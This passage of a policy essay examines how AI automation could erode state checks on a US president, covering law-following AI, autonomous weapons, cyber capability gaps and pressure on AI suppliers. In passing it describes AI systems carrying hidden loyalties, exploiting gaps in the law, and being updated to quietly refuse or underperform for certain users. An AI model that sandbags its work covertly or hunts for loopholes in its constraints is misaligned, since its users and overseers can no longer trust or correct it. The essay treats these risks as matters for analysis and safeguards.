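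According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), leaders also cannot badly mistreat the population that supplies their soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. American soldiers come from every state, so a president who attacks one state's residents is attacking some soldiers' families. Replacing soldiers with drones would remove that family connection.

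Human refusal to follow orders can be decisive. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. South Korea is not a federation, and its governors would have had no soldiers of their own to send if those commanders had obeyed.

Automation would also make the states' power to prosecute federal agents less effective. The prospect of a murder charge twenty years from now may deter an ICE officer, but it would not deter a machine. Although prosecutors could still charge the person who gave the order, that person might be in Washington and could claim that the software misread an instruction. According to Lawfare, it may also be hard to prove that an online attack came from a federal AI system.

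### More important, and possibly weaker

If AI replaced federal soldiers and officials, no federal staff would be left to refuse an unlawful order, but governors would still have their own forces. The federal government would also need less state and local help, so governors would have less leverage from withholding it. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two effects combine. Suppose an unlawful order fails if federal staff refuse it or if the states resist it effectively, and that the two are independent.

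| | Federal staff stop it | States stop it | Order succeeds | Reduction due to the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human federal staff | 80% | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| Automated staff, states as strong as before | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20 points |
| Automated staff, weaker states | 0% | 5% | 95% | 5 points |

In the second row, the states prevent five times as many abuses as in the first, but the president also succeeds five times as often. In the third row, automation has made local help nearly unnecessary, so the states are the only check left, and they fail 19 times in 20.

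The first row may overstate how likely federal staff are to refuse orders, since no Guard unit is on record as refusing federalization in 2025. If people seldom refuse, automation weakens the check less than it seems to. The two chances are also unlikely to be independent. Brizola's police gave army officers time to change sides, but extra time would not have the same effect on machines trained only to obey.

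### Immigration enforcement, step by step

Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that finds every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. ICE officers would then carry out millions of these actions. The president might even argue that the constitutional duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed requires this, since a lack of staff would no longer be an excuse. Penalties would be harsher in practice than Congress intended, because Congress wrote them expecting officials to overlook minor cases.

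Officers still make the arrests in this example. Going through the whole process shows where Washington would continue to need local people.

| Step | What AI could do | Remaining need for local people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify who may be deportable | Match visa, travel and other federal records | Little for overstays; more for people with no federal record, whom local arrests and fingerprints bring to light |
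| Find them | Search faces, license plates and purchased data | Some, because cities and states own many of the cameras |
| Prepare the case | Fill in forms, summarize files and draft charges | None |
| Arrest them | Choose the time and place | Jails make arrests much cheaper, but agents can work without them |
| Detain them | Assign beds and transport | County cells, until federal or private sites replace them |
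| Hear the case and deport them | Translate, summarize and book flights | Very little; immigration judges work for the Justice Department |

AI would take over the desk work first, which might make local jails more valuable to ICE for a while. If a system flagged a million people, ICE would not have enough officers to arrest them all on the street in a year. In the earlier invented example, a street arrest took 48 officer-hours and a jail pickup took 4. A million street arrests would need 48 million officer-hours, while 22,000 officers working 1,800 hours a year supply fewer than 40 million, even if they do nothing else.

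Better surveillance would change this. If AI could tell agents exactly when someone leaves home alone, a street arrest might take four officers three hours, or 12 officer-hours. A thousand arrests would then take 8,000 officer-hours if half were jail pickups, and 12,000 if every jail refused to help. The governors' refusal would therefore still reduce ICE's arrests by a third, compared with 46 percent before. But the 26,000 officer-hours that once produced 1,000 arrests with the jails' help would now produce nearly 2,200 without it.

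Robots that could safely arrest and guard people would remove most of the remaining need for human soldiers and officials. Rozenshtein's example does not depend on such robots, and handling a frightened family in a stairwell is much harder for a machine than matching two databases.

A government could use the same tools against the people who refuse. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes a system that combines lawfully collected records, looks for possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to investigate only its opponents. Federal prosecutors subpoenaed Minnesota's leaders in 2026 without such a system. With one, a president could search every sheriff's mortgage applications and tax returns for mistakes, and might then threaten sheriffs with prosecution instead of arguing with them about jails.

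### When the Guard or the state police are automated

In 1957 the Army had to estimate how many Arkansas guardsmen would obey a federal call. A president would not need such an estimate for an automated unit. Federalizing it could mean changing its access codes, which takes seconds and does not require an adjutant general to forward any papers.

A governor might lose control of an automated unit even earlier. The federal government pays for most of the National Guard's equipment, so it would probably supply the robots, their software and updates. If federal technicians could switch the machines off, the governor could use them only if the president did not object. The unit would still legally belong to the state, but it would no longer meet the condition of separate command.

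Davidson and colleagues suggest that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only when several people approve, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. An automated Guard could similarly require approval from both the governor and the president before using force inside the state. That would keep a lawless president from using the unit, but the same rule would have let Governor Faubus block Eisenhower's use of the Arkansas Guard. Letting a court break the tie would help with both problems. These rules would not stop a president from sending the Army's own autonomous weapons.

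Governors may be tempted to automate their police for the same reasons as presidents. An automated patrol would not quietly run license plate searches for immigration agents, as some officers do. A governor could also order it to stand between federal agents and a march without worrying that officers might not show up.

But the state's residents would lose a protection against their own governor. A governor with obedient machines could close schools, break strikes or keep voters away from the polls without having to persuade any troopers to help. Davidson and colleagues' argument about heads of state also applies to governors, on a smaller scale.

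Automation could also undo the advantage of having many separate police forces. If most of them bought the same system, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could disable them all at once. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that militaries use AI from several independent developers. States would need to do the same, and to check that products with different names do not rely on the same underlying model.

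A standoff could also escalate faster if state and federal forces were both automated. When federal officers blocked state investigators from a shooting scene in Minneapolis in January 2026, the investigators went to a judge. If both governments had sent machines with orders to secure the same street, the machines might have clashed before anyone could reach a judge.

### Which commander should a lawful machine obey?

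One response is to train government AI to follow the law and refuse unlawful orders, which O'Keefe and others call law-following AI. If this worked, it could strengthen some checks. Judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and Lawfare asks whether the executive branch's AI could comply with court orders automatically. Such AI would obey a ruling even if the president ignored it, which courts have never been able to ensure with human soldiers.

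Forethought lists basic practical questions that remain open, such as which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. O'Keefe adds that every body of law has gaps and that a capable AI will be good at finding them. Requiring the AI to obey the law would not stop it from using those gaps.

Davidson and colleagues consider several ways to handle unclear cases and find a danger in each. An AI that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives those people too much power. One that defers completely to a committee or a court would let that body take over. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find wording that nobody anticipated. They recommend testing systems on as many strange cases as possible before deployment. AI also tends to know less than people do about its surroundings, so a commander could mislead it.

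The American Guard would be an unusually hard test, because the same unit has two possible commanders and the law moves it between them.

| Situation | What a law-following system should do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The president lawfully federalizes a unit over the governor's objection | Obey the president | Telling a valid call-up from an invalid one |
| A court orders the unit's return and the president ignores it | Obey the governor | Confirming that the ruling is genuine and still in force |
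| The governor orders the unit to defy a court, as Faubus did | Refuse | The governor may claim that keeping order requires it |
| Both claim command and no court has ruled | Unsettled | Delay may favor the side that is breaking the law |

Law-following AI that relies on court orders can't respond to an illegal call-up faster than the courts do. In Los Angeles, a system that always followed the latest court order in force would have served the president for about six months under a call-up that the appeals court later found probably illegal.

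For the last row, a cautious default would be to continue rescue work but use no force against people until a court has ruled. The ruling would have to arrive through a channel that neither government controls, because otherwise one of them could block or forge it. This default would have kept guardsmen from turning students away at Little Rock, but it would also have kept them from using force to protect the students against a mob. In Brasília in 2023, it would have prevented the use of force to remove rioters from Congress before a court ruled.

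A rule against using autonomous weapons on people inside the country would avoid the question of who is in command. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest such a rule, under which only human soldiers would deal with any uprising. As with a seven-day limit on deployments, everyone could see when someone had broken it. Their version allows the weapons to be used against foreign invaders, an exception a president could abuse by calling migrants invaders, as Texas did.

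Someone also has to make the government adopt these limits and follow them. O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI from certain sensitive uses, possibly including domestic military deployments, unless Congress has approved the particular system by law. The president would have to submit a detailed plan, with test results and safeguards, and employees and suppliers who deliberately evaded the ban would face penalties. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical staff. Enforcing the criminal penalties would also depend on federal prosecutors, as it does under the Posse Comitatus Act.

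AI suppliers might use contracts to limit how the government uses their systems. A president cannot rewrite a contract alone, but the government can punish a company that seeks such limits. In 2026 the Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's request for assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. O'Keefe reports that a California judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

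### How far has automation gone?

As of late 2026, AI is far from replacing federal soldiers and officials. Lawfare acknowledges that it has yet to transform the executive branch fundamentally and that governments are slow to adopt software. Some of the changes under way are administrative, such as a pilot program the Pentagon announced in October that uses AI to manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This is a modest step, but decisions about secrecy affect what Congress, judges and state investigators can find out.

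Military plans are more ambitious. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level commands that direct operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also create its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November memo aims for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

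The planned command is for using drones in war, and people will still staff it. It does not show that the federal government intends to send robots into American cities. But it would put many autonomous systems under one commander, whereas Davidson and colleagues want to keep any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could withdraw it at any time. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and using technical barriers to restrict where the weapons work.

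*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on an online forum, argues that robot soldiers may obey orders that people would balk at, so that military power no longer depends on popular support. One commenter replied that governments hold territory with riflemen, police and the population's acceptance, and that no practical number of robots could secure a mine against truly hostile neighbors. Another reader thought the disagreement depended on whether the government was willing to kill or expel those neighbors.

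This is a version of Hamilton's point about distance. A president with too few soldiers to occupy fifty states might make up the shortage with AI, but would still find it difficult to govern people who refuse to work, pay taxes or give information. Governing them would be easier if AI did the work and generated most of the tax revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A president who wanted only to stay in office might not need much cooperation from hostile states.

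Software can replace analysts, clerks and lawyers before robots can replace soldiers and jailers, so federal officials may lose much of their power to refuse orders while the federal government still needs people to make arrests and guard cells. During that period, a governor's control of separate police and jails would matter more than it does today. It would matter less once robots could do the physical work too.

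## Can states hold out if their AI is weaker than the national government's?

State police and jails depend on computers, and a president with better AI might break into them, or defeat a state's drones with fewer of his own. The capability gap is the difference between the AI the national government can use and the AI a state can use. It can be measured in months, in cost, or by the tasks that only one of them can do. A state whose AI is only a few months behind may still be unable to do a particular task that the national government can do.

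### How many months behind?

A state can normally buy the same publicly available AI models as anyone else. It falls behind if suppliers cut it off, or if the national government has models that nobody else can buy yet. A state that lost its suppliers would have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far that fallback lags proprietary models by looking up how long ago a public proprietary model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

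Many governors would have to use the American model rather than a Chinese one, which nearly doubles the lag. Texas, New York and Virginia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and if a governor used Chinese software to resist a president, the president could easily allege foreign influence.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months across many abilities since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, in which case the private tests better indicate how the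 models would perform on unfamiliar work.

All these figures compare public models, and a national government might get stronger ones early. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. In August 2026, OpenAI was assessing an unreleased model called Astra and could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, had a later version for four days in November before its public launch.

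AISI's copy also had its cyber safeguards switched off, while the public gets a more restricted product. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. A state security team might therefore pay for the same model as a federal agency but be unable to use it to try some attacks on its own network.

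Federal agencies don't always have the best AI either. CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyberdefense, got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in June 2026, two months after AISI published its tests of the model. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports that the agency had no clear guidance from the White House about it.

### What a delay costs

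In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a state that is *t* months behind pays what the leaders paid *t* months ago, or roughly 13^(*t*/12) times today's price. The same ability would cost about 1.9 times as much with a three-month lag and about 3.6 times as much with a six-month lag.

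| What trails the best public models | Source | Lag | Cost of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | Raschka | 93 days | 1.9 times |
| Best open-weight models in 2026, overall | Epoch AI | 4 months | 2.4 times |
| Amazon Ergo, overall | Raschka | 177 days | 3.5 times |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months | 3.6–4.5 times |
| Open-weight models on private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months | 5.5–8.5 times |

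If the national government got each model two months before release, the lag for a state using Ergo would grow to almost eight months, and the multiple would rise from 3.5 to 5.3.

The multiples are probably too high for work that open-weight models can already do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12, or 40 percent as much. Epoch AI's trend predicts 43 percent after four months, so a state that waited for GLM-5.2 would have paid about what the leaders should have been paying by then. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for a proprietary model of similar ability released five months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is half the price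 of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

A state could afford to run such a model. Ergo's parameters, about 1.1 trillion at one byte each, take up 1.1 terabytes of memory, which one or two high-end AI servers can hold. Each server costs several hundred thousand dollars, less than a police helicopter. Serving a whole state government would take many more servers, but California, with a budget of about $321 billion for fiscal 2026, could buy them. California could not easily build a frontier model, because the largest AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars and nearly every state has to balance its budget.

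The volume of work matters too. If a state spends a tenth as much on AI as the national government and pays 3.6 times as much for each task, it gets one thirty-sixth as much work done. This hardly matters for drafting a lawsuit, since a court will read only one complaint, but it matters a great deal for checking millions of lines of code for security holes.

The gap can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If AI progress sped up until prices fell 100-fold a year, a state six months behind would pay ten times as much for the same capability, instead of 3.6 times as much.

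### What money cannot buy

Some tasks are beyond a weaker model at any price a state could plausibly pay. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier test networks had a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, and Constantin adds the run counts and prices.

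| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI was starting to release GPT-5.6 in late June 2026. By mid-November, its successor could break into this network every time, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. A government five months behind would have failed to break in, rather than just paying three times as much to succeed. Repeated attempts might eventually work if each had a small chance of success, but real defenders would probably notice the failures.

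The best open-weight model has not caught up with this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new networks and neither completed the hardest.

A governor has little lawful use for breaking into networks, but a president could break into the state's. If no one involved refuses, $168 might buy access to a police dispatch system, and many county networks are probably much less secure than Zero Energy. A state can defend itself by using AI to find its own weaknesses first, but if its AI is six months behind, the attacker may find weaknesses that the state can't.

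Real attacks might not go this smoothly. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found that it could exploit serious flaws in a range of systems. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". An alert security team with good backups would still make an attack slower and easier to detect, which would help a state that wanted to expose the president.

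Weaker AI is also dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A state could threaten to retaliate with tools like these, but doing so would break federal law and give the president the emergency he had been claiming.

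### How many drones make up for worse ones?

If the two governments' drones ever fought, numbers could partly make up for quality. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out how during the First World War. Suppose *F* federal drones face *S* state drones, each federal drone destroys *f* state drones per minute, and each state drone destroys *s* federal ones. The losses are then

d*S*/d*t* = −*fF* and d*F*/d*t* = −*sS*.

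Multiplying the first equation by *sS* and the second by *fF* makes the right-hand sides equal, so *sS*² − *fF*² stays constant during the fight. The sides are evenly matched when *sS*² = *fF*². If each state drone is *k* times less effective, so that *f* = *ks*, the state needs √*k* times as many drones to match the federal force. A state whose drones are four times less effective needs only twice as many, and one whose drones are nine times less effective needs three times as many.

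A larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. This helps a state with many cheap drones, but it is much more help to a president who can concentrate on one state. In this invented example, the president has 10,000 drones, each state has 2,000, and every fight continues until one side has none left.

| Who fights the president's 10,000 drones | Quality of state drones | Federal drones left |
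|---|---|---|
| One state | Equal | 9,798 |
| Five states, one after another | Equal | 8,944 |
| Five states together | Equal | 0, with both sides destroyed |
| Five states together | Four times less effective | 8,660 |
| Ten states together | Four times less effective | 0, with both sides destroyed |

With the same drones, five states destroy about a tenth of the federal fleet if they fight separately and all of it if they fight together. Better federal AI doubles the number of states that have to join, which makes the coordination problem in Weingast's theory harder.

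The square law assumes that every drone can find and hit every enemy drone. In a city, buildings might force drones to meet one at a time, and a state would then need *k* times as many drones instead of √*k* times as many. The square law has often fitted real battles badly. It also breaks down completely if one side's AI can jam or take over the other side's drones, because extra drones would then be useless or would fight for the enemy. The hacking results make that a serious possibility. A governor who built a large fleet anyway would give the president a reason to seize it early, as the Yugoslav army tried to seize Slovenia's weapons.

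### What the states have now

No state is close to having such a fleet, or much AI of its own.

| Resource | Present position | How Washington could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Large, with their own taxes | Withhold grants, which fund about a third of state spending |
| Computing | New York's Empire AI serves universities; California has planned a public cluster, CalCompute | Give federal orders priority for scarce chips |
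| Police drones | About 1,500 agencies have them, nearly all unarmed | Close the airspace, which federal regulators control |
| Guard cyber units | A few thousand people across most states | Federalize them |
| Power to stop hostile drones | Congress extended it to trained state and local police in December 2025 | Control the training and the list of approved equipment |

Empire AI, with more than $400 million in public and private money, is one of the largest of these computing projects. It was set up for research, so a governor who wanted to use it in a crisis would first have to interrupt scientists' use of it. But a shared cluster would be a sensible place to keep an open-weight model ready.

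The Guard's cyber units are probably the most useful of these resources. Minnesota's governor called on them in July 2025, when an attack disabled much of St. Paul's computer network. A president could federalize them with the same order that federalizes the infantry, and a state might lose its best defenders just before a federal cyberattack. Civilian staff and volunteers in a state defense force would be harder to take, though few states have recruited skilled people into one.

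The new police power to stop drones would not help states much against the president. Police may use it against drones that pose a credible threat at places such as stadiums and prisons. Shooting down a federal drone would be a crime under a different law, and an officer who did it would need a judge to excuse it.

### Suppliers that Washington can pressure

Most states will get their best AI from a few American companies, all of which also deal with the national government. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic invited states and other government agencies to use its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their systems. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic would accept at most 100 members. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, the $100,000 in credits would pay for about 600 attempts.

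Two days later the federal government issued an export control order over fears that foreign military intelligence might misuse Anthropic's newest models. In response, Anthropic disabled two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). After two weeks the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and shared details of the first users with the authorities.

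The order was about foreigners, and there is no sign that anyone meant it to hurt the states. It still shows that a president can remove the best models from every state in an afternoon, with an order that doesn't mention state governments, and can then approve who gets them back. A president who wanted to divide the states could restore access to friendly ones first. This is the "attack A, reward B" strategy from Cason and Mui's experiment, and the president would give up nothing to provide the reward.

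The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk were a different kind of pressure. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that on October 13 the company sought a rehearing. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

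The designation concerns military purchasing and does not forbid states to use Anthropic's models. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that California's government announced a partnership with the company in June, during the dispute. So a company in trouble with the president may still serve a state that opposes him, and may even want the business more. A company with larger federal contracts to lose might decide differently. If the final rulings favor the federal government, suppliers will have more reason to avoid a dispute with it over a state customer.

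The appeals court's reasoning also applies to states. If a supplier's influence over its own model endangers the Pentagon, it endangers a state more, because the federal government might pressure the supplier to use it against the state. An update could make the model refuse certain requests from a governor's office, or carry them out slightly worse, and the state's staff might never notice.

Pressure on AI suppliers also hurts Washington. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency, which does much of the government's hacking, lost access to the model during Anthropic's supply chain dispute. A president who punishes the company with the best model reduces the national government's advantage over the states. This restrains the president somewhat while one company leads, but much less when three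 or four have models of similar quality.

### Powers that do not need equal AI

Most of what states did against the president in 2025 and 2026 required no AI. California sued within two days of the first Guard order. Its lawyers could have worked faster with AI, but a model three months behind the best would have been good enough, because judges set the pace of a case. The national government could try to overwhelm state lawyers with AI-written filings, though courts can limit how much each side submits.

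States also collect their own taxes, so they can pay police and prosecutors without federal permission. Better federal AI does not change a sheriff's legal authority to release a prisoner on the usual date, though it can make the release less of a setback for the president.

States' control of territory may become more useful, because the national government's AI needs data centers, which need land, water and electricity, and states regulate most of these. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. A governor could refuse permits for new sites, which would matter over several years, but a president could build on military bases or in friendlier states instead. Cutting off electricity to a running center would be much riskier. Courts would probably treat it as unlawful interference if federal agencies were using the center, and hospitals and businesses in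 other states might depend on the same machines.

A governor's public legitimacy comes from votes, and a president can't take it away with a better AI model. But the governor has to reach people to use that legitimacy. In 1961 Governor Brizola reached them with a radio station and some armed police to guard it. This would still work against a president who could flood every phone with false messages, as long as people knew which station to trust.

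These powers require a state's systems to keep working, which is much easier than matching federal AI. Police need radios that work when the dispatch software is down, jails need printed lists of prisoners and release dates, and payroll offices need backups that no network can reach. Election offices already have an advantage, since nearly all American votes leave a paper record. These measures are cheap compared with a drone fleet, and they would also protect the state from criminals. But a big city could not run on paper for months, because dispatchers who handle thousands of calls a day would soon make dangerous mistakes.

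### Closing the gap, and what it would cost

The simplest remedy is to guarantee that states get the same models as federal agencies on the same day. This would take an act of Congress, which the president might veto. States could instead sign contracts that guarantee access and require notice before any cutoff, but a federal order would override them. The guarantee should cover all fifty states or none, because otherwise a president could give early access only to allied states.

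If all fifty states held a model that can break into well-defended networks, spies and thieves would have fifty more places to steal it from. Governors could also use it against residents, journalists or political opponents. Supporters of giving states the same access as the national government have to explain why an unrestricted hacking tool is safer with a governor than with a president.

States could get most of an AI model's defensive benefit without having the model themselves. Before releasing each new model, an AI company could use it to search state networks for weaknesses, then give each state a list of them and time to fix them. This would not give the states a means of attacking anyone. Anthropic's offer to the states comes close to this, but the states would need a lasting commitment instead of a limited trial, and companies would need the states' permission to search their networks.

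Keeping an open-weight model on its own machines would protect a state from suddenly losing its suppliers, which is a separate problem from having weaker AI. AISI points out that providers cannot change or withdraw such models once people have downloaded them. But providers also can't restore safeguards that someone has removed, and the strongest open-weight models may be Chinese. A state would also need staff who had practiced with the model before the crisis. Ten states could share the cost, provided that each kept its own copy.

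Buying from several companies helps if a president puts pressure on only one of them. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 20 percent chance of cutting off a state. The chance of losing all three is less than 1 percent if the cutoffs are independent, but 20 percent if a single federal order covers every supplier. The events of June 2026 looked more like a shared cutoff, since restrictions reached both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks. An open-weight model is therefore a better backup than a third American subscription.

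None of these measures would let a state fight automated federal forces. Extending shared control to the military's AI would make the capability gap matter less, because the stronger federal machines would not use force inside a state without its governor's approval. But an unjust governor could withhold approval, as with an automated Guard, and the rule would fail if the president could secretly install software that ignored it. States would need inspectors to check each update, with AI good enough to find a hidden loyalty in the software.

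Current proposals mostly leave the states out. O'Keefe's proposal relies on Congress. The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues describe mainly divide power among companies and the parts of a national government, though their worry about a small group keeping the best AI for itself could easily justify including governors. Anthropic's June offer named the states as customers who needed better security, but it gave them no say over what the national government does with the same technology.
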